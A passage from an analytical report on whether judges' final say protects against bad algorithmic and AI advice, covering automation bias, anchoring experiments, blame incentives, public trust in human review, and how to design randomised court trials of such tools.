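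These are arguments about how influence could work, and researchers have measured very little of it. Nielsen and colleagues came closest to measuring it when they asked students whether the plaintiff should win. Seeing a summary made no detectable difference to their answers, even though the summaries stated allegations as facts. One began "Defendant discriminated against Plaintiff on the basis of his race", which the plaintiff still had to prove.

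That is mildly reassuring, but the test was easy. Each student had the full complaint on the same screen, and the researchers used only summaries that two lawyers had judged publishable. Each summary was a single sentence about one side's document, so it couldn't favour one party's evidence over the other's. With about 50 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a small shift.

The Pakistan study found more AI-generated text in judgments, which shows that text from AI drafts reaches the final version, but it did not measure whether the outcomes differed. A court could test for influence by giving judges the same file with one of two accurate summaries, chosen at random, and comparing their rulings. A similar experiment could give half the judges a draft before they decide and the other half the same draft afterwards.

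## Does the judge's final say protect against bad advice?

A judge with the final say can still follow bad advice or reject good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants, leads judges to follow bad advice. Less obviously, it also leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, if a summary leaves out a defence, the judge might never look for one. Judges reject good advice because they distrust the tool or trust their own hunches too much.

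The number of overrides does not show which mistake judges are making. In this invented example, a tool recommends release or detention in 100 cases and is wrong in 20:

| | Judge who never overrides | Judge who overrides 30 at random | Judge who overrides 30 and catches 16 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice followed | 20 | 14 | 4 |
| Good advice rejected | 0 | 24 | 14 |
| All errors | 20 | 38 | 18 |

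The judge who overrides at random nearly doubles the tool's errors. The judge who catches 16 of the tool's 20 mistakes also rejects 14 good recommendations, so she ends up with 18 errors, only two fewer than the tool. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only when more than half of them are right.

### Do oversight rules excuse bad tools?

Many laws rely on an official's power to override an algorithm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills. He argued that most research contradicts the policies' central assumption that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong.

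Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by machine, which an agency can get around by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Others stress that officials keep their discretion. The most demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means officials can override the tool, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. Green found problems with each condition. People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them trust advice more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

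Even an accurate forecast can distort a decision. Green cites simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

Green also objects that oversight rules make bad tools acceptable. Officials who would not trust an algorithm to decide alone adopt it because a human will check it, and then nobody fixes the algorithm. His main example is the *Loomis* ruling on COMPAS scores in Wisconsin. If a score may only support a sentence that the judge would have imposed anyway, there is no reason to use it, because it can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

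This dilemma is a good criticism of the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence, which was that the score had made no difference. It is a weaker criticism of the rule the court laid down, because that rule lets judges use scores to find low-risk people for alternatives to prison, and a score used this way can change the outcome.

Frequent overrides show that judges don't simply accept risk scores, but they don't show that judges correct the scores' errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find the field evidence reassuring because judges often override the scores and show no sign of using them as a shortcut. This answers only part of Green's argument, since he accepts that American judges often depart from the advice. He argues that they usually do so for the worse, by detaining people whom the tool would release and by treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same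 score.

Research published since Green's article is more mixed. In Dane County, following the formula alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the commissioners' decisions did, so their final say protected some defendants from a harsh formula. But in the study of 62 bail judges, about 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The value of the final say depends on how good the advice is and on whether the judge has useful information that the tool lacks.

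Green would require agencies to justify a tool in writing before adopting it, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and submit that justification for public review and approval. This is sensible, but judges using the tool should be compared with judges working without it, who also make systematic errors. Green notes that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. He also argues that if a tool omits something essential, its developers should add it or the agency should stop using the tool. But no developer can list everything that might matter, such as a hospital stay that caused a missed hearing, so judges will always need to override the tool in some cases.

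### How numbers influence judges

People's estimates of a quantity tend to shift towards a number they have just seen, even if that number is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it could affect any judge who sees a score, a predicted sentence or a suggested award.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) tested whether a random sentencing demand influences legal professionals in Germany. According to *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006), practising judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read a file about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. They were told that the number was random, but those who saw nine months still gave higher sentences.

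In another of these experiments, the participants produced the demand themselves by rolling dice that the researchers had loaded. Although 79% of them said the number was not relevant to their sentence, it influenced them too. *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes the people who rolled the dice as judges, but by Englich's own account they were junior lawyers. Experience seems to offer no protection, though, because in related studies experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

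American judges respond to anchors too, as Rachlinski and colleagues found in several earlier experiments with invented cases:

| Who decided | Number they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federal magistrate judges, on a serious injury | $75,000, the minimum for a federal case, in a frivolous motion to dismiss | Average award of $882,000, against $1,249,000 without the motion |
| Administrative law judges, on a racist dismissal | $415,300, an award that the claimant had seen on a television show | Median award of $50,000, against $6,250 without the figure |
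| Bankruptcy judges, on a new interest rate for a loan | 21%, the original rate, which the Supreme Court had called irrelevant | A higher rate than judges set without this figure |

Their newer experiments, with more than 600 trial judges in three countries, suggest that the format of a number also matters. Judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months instead of years. The designer of a sentencing tool might therefore change the length of sentences just by choosing the unit.

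Written reasons may not help much. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research in which people who had to explain their choices were less prone to anchoring. But when the researchers asked judges to explain their damages awards, an irrelevant figure influenced the awards as much as before.

Judges may take more care in real cases than in invented ones, but Rachlinski and colleagues also cite a study of real sentences in Maryland. Mistakes on court forms had produced incorrect sentencing recommendations, which influenced the sentences judges imposed. This is close to a field test of bad advice, and the judges' final say did not fully protect the defendants.

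Unlike a roll of the dice, a risk score contains some information, so a judge should give it some weight. But judges seem unable to ignore a number completely even when they know it is worthless, and they will seldom know when a tool's output is wrong.

### Does it help to decide first?

Judges might resist bad advice better if they formed a view before seeing it. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. In the first, 150 laypeople in Spain each read three criminal cases with seven witness statements. In each case, the statements all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. About half the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgment, and the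 others saw it afterwards.

Incorrect ratings made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when people saw the rating before judging. Part of this result is unsurprising, because advice cannot influence a judgment already given. In court, it also matters whether a judge who has formed a sound view keeps it after seeing bad advice.

Agudo and colleagues describe two more informative experiments. In one, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked people to estimate the chance that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants were most accurate when they made one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards. In the other, people had to identify which ingredient in a meal had the most carbohydrate. Those who answered before seeing an incorrect AI suggestion did better than those who saw it first, but both groups showed some automation bias.

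Green and Chen's research also shows that people can use advice too little and still use it in a biased way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw the algorithm's predictions were more accurate than those who did not, but much less accurate than the algorithm, so they would have done better by following it more. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants followed it more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

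Deciding before seeing advice may make people too reluctant to change their minds. In a 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer's prediction, and could then revise their own. They revised it in only 7% of cases. This reluctance helps when the advice is bad, but it also means people benefit less from good advice.

Officials in Catalonia, Spain, seem to have the opposite problem. They use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that prisoners will reoffend. An official sees the tool's rating first, then confirms or changes it. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials disagree with the tool only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rates as high-risk reoffend.

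Suppose RisCanvi makes 1,000 assessments and rates 100 people as high-risk, 82 of whom would not reoffend. If officials change 32 ratings, and every change lowers the rating of one of those 82 people, the other 50 will still be rated high-risk. Not all of these ratings are mistakes, since high risk does not mean that a person is certain to reoffend. But officials who change so few ratings cannot be doing much to correct the tool.

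None of these experiments tested judges. Agudo and colleagues cite earlier work by Green and Chen to support the view that laypeople and professionals behave alike, but judges know the law and have to answer for their decisions. The largest recent experiment with sitting judges, the trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan, doesn't fill this gap because the results Mehmood and colleagues reported don't show what judges did when the assistant was wrong. This matters because only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with large language models beforehand, so few can have known what kinds of error to expect.

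### Who gets the blame?

Even a judge who spots bad advice may have reasons to follow it. If she overrides the tool and the decision turns out badly, the record shows that she ignored a warning. If she follows it and the decision turns out badly, she can point to the tool. Suppose *q* is the chance, in her view, that the tool is wrong, *b* is the blame for a mistaken override, and *f* is the blame for following mistaken advice. An override lowers the blame she can expect only if

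(1 − *q*) × *b* < *q* × *f*

which is the same as *q* > *b*/(*b* + *f*). If both mistakes bring equal blame, she should override whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If *b* is 10 and *f* is 3, she has to be 77% sure. A judge who cared only about blame would then follow advice that she thought was 70% likely to be wrong.

The pressure to follow the tool is stronger when it recommends detention. A judge who releases someone against its advice may see that person's next arrest in the newspaper, while a judge who detains someone against its advice runs little risk, because nobody can observe that the person would have stayed out of trouble. This could help explain why American judges so often override recommendations to release. The results in Kentucky also fit this account, but don't prove it.

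Green argues that oversight rules also make the official who handles the case a scapegoat for errors that mostly come from the choices of agency leaders and software companies.

In China, some software gives a warning when a judgment deviates from those in similar cases. A judge's managers may see these warnings and put pressure on her. The warning shows only that the planned result is unusual, whereas a search for similar cases gives the judge earlier rulings whose reasons she can compare with the case at hand.

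Suppose thefts of a certain amount usually lead to 10 to 14 months in prison, and a judge plans to impose 6 months because the defendant stole to pay for a child's operation. Software that does not account for motive will flag the sentence. The judge can keep it and explain why, or raise it to 10 months to avoid a conversation with a supervisor. The best argument for the warning is that it would also stop a judge who had misread the sentencing range.

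There is little good evidence on which of these happens more often. Nobody seems to have tested the warnings by withholding them in a random half of cases, as Dane County did with its risk score. More uniform sentences would not settle the question, because correcting mistakes and suppressing justified exceptions both narrow the range. Researchers would need to compare draft judgments with final ones in flagged cases, and only the courts have the drafts.

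### Why a human reviewer reassures people

A judge's final say also affects how the public sees a decision. For *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions about bail, sentences or arbitration claims. In some versions a person decided alone, in others an algorithm did, and in the rest a person checked what the algorithm had recommended. Some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which summarises an earlier version of the research.

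Participants considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than those by a human. Adding a human reviewer removed this gap, even when the review was minimal. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), a separate experiment with 264 people, participants also rated joint human-AI decisions much like human ones.

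This is useful for courts because people are more likely to obey the law when they think its procedures are fair. It also suggests that a court can adopt an advisory tool without losing public trust, as long as a judge still decides.

People may trust the reviewer whether or not the review is any good. Chen and colleagues call this "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. Suppose two courts use the same unreliable tool. In one, the judge studies each file for 20 minutes, and in the other, the judge signs after 20 seconds. If the public considers both courts equally fair, the second has no reputational reason to spend more time, and its lower costs may even make it look better run.

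Other reassuring features could mislead people in a similar way. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (*Having Your Day in Robot Court*) found that giving people a hearing and making an AI judge's decisions easier to interpret reduced the fairness gap. Henning and Langenbach (*Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, 2024) found that sufficiently individualised reasons largely closed it for automated public decisions. But a language model can write such reasons for almost any result, so they do not prove that anyone weighed the case.

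These experiments measure the reactions of people with nothing at stake. A defendant who watches a judge sign after 20 seconds may be less forgiving. Still, the results suggest that public confidence is not reliable evidence that oversight works.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Having judges record a provisional view before they see the score has the best support of the safeguards that change what a judge sees, although that support comes from experiments with laypeople. At a bail hearing, this step would take only a few seconds. The software could hide the score until the commissioner had ticked "cash bail" or "signature bond". The commissioner could then change the decision, and the court would learn how often the score had prompted a change.

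When writing a judgment, the judge could note who should win and why before opening an AI draft. Norway's bar association wants a stricter rule, according to *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026). The association was responding to draft guidance from the Norwegian courts administration that would let AI draft summaries of the facts, check consistency and build templates from earlier cases. It fears that a well-written draft would set the premises for the judge's analysis. It would accept AI at most for language, structure and proofreading, once the judge has finished the text.

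That would protect the judge's reasoning from the draft, but it would also give up most of the time an assistant can save and prevent the assistant from pointing out a document the judge had overlooked. A court could instead let the assistant check for overlooked documents after the judge has written the reasons, when automation bias should do less harm.

The evidence for showing users how often a tool is wrong is weaker. Participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues knew that the computer was right 68% of the time, which may be one reason they rarely followed it. Officials using RisCanvi do not see how often its high-risk ratings prove wrong. But the two groups differed in many other ways, so the comparison does not show that displaying the error rate affected how often people followed the advice.

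A judge also can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations are wrong. A range for each person, such as a 10% to 40% chance of missing court, would be more specific, but the judge might anchor on its upper end. Rachlinski and colleagues found that judges awarded higher damages when they knew of a legal cap. If the output can be checked, a link to the evidence is probably more useful. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment on default judgments, students caught most of the assistant's mistakes with the help of links to the relevant pages.

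Logging overrides takes little effort, but nobody seems to have tested whether it improves decisions. The software should record both agreements and overrides automatically, so that disagreeing takes no extra work. Managers should not use the log to rank or discipline judges, because that would have the same effect as a deviation warning. The log could protect a judge from unfair blame by showing that many colleagues had received the same bad advice. It can't always show which overrides were right, because of the selective labels problem.

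### How many hearings does a test need?

A court can measure how much a tool influences judges by withholding the tool's advice in randomly chosen cases. The tool should still compute and store its recommendation in those cases, as Wang and Baiocchi assume in their trial design. The court can then compare how often judges depart from the recommendation when they see it and when they don't.

In Dane County, commissioners departed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when they had the printout. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, so they must have departed from the recommendation in about 36% of cases without it. The printout therefore seems to have changed roughly one in six of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against the recommendation (5.6 ÷ 35.6), assuming that it never led commissioners to reject a recommendation they would otherwise have followed.

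The number of hearings a court needs depends on the size of the effect it wants to detect. Suppose judges detain 30% of people without the tool, and the court wants to know whether the tool reduces this to 25%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the test's power). The usual formula is

hearings per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

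where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detention rates, 1.96 reflects the 5% risk, and 0.84 reflects the 80% power. This gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,250 hearings in each group. A county with as many cases as Dane County had in the first year of its trial would need about 16 months.

Other designs need more hearings:

| Fall in detention | What the court randomises | Share without advice | Hearings in total |
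|---|---|---|---|
| From 30% to 25% | Hearings | Half | 2,500 |
| From 30% to 25% | Hearings | One in ten | 7,250 |
| From 30% to 28% | Hearings | Half | 16,100 |
| From 30% to 25% | Judges, with 50 hearings each | Half | 8,600 |

A court that believes in its tool may prefer to withhold it in only one case in ten. That would leave about 725 people without it, instead of 1,250, but the test would take almost three times as long.

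The last row assumes that 5% of the variation in decisions comes from differences between judges, which multiplies the required number by 3.45 (1 + 49 × 0.05). The court would need about 172 judges, so only a large state or a national system could run the test. But randomising judges avoids a problem with randomising case by case, where seeing the tool in some cases can change how a judge decides the others (Raji and Liu; Wang and Baiocchi).

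A fall in detention would show that the tool influences judges, but not that their decisions are better. To show an improvement, the court would also have to compare missed hearings and arrests, which usually requires more cases.

Courts also need to know whether judges notice bad advice. They could test this with closed files in training sessions, since they can't deliberately give wrong recommendations in real cases. Each judge would decide several cases with the tool's output, and researchers would plant an error in the output for a random half of the cases, such as a wrong date, a missing witness or a score that belongs to someone else. The final say can fail when judges accept bad advice or reject good advice, so researchers would measure the share of planted errors that judges caught and the share of correct outputs that they rejected. Finding participants should be possible, because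 Rachlinski and colleagues recruited hundreds of judges at judicial education conferences for their anchoring experiments.
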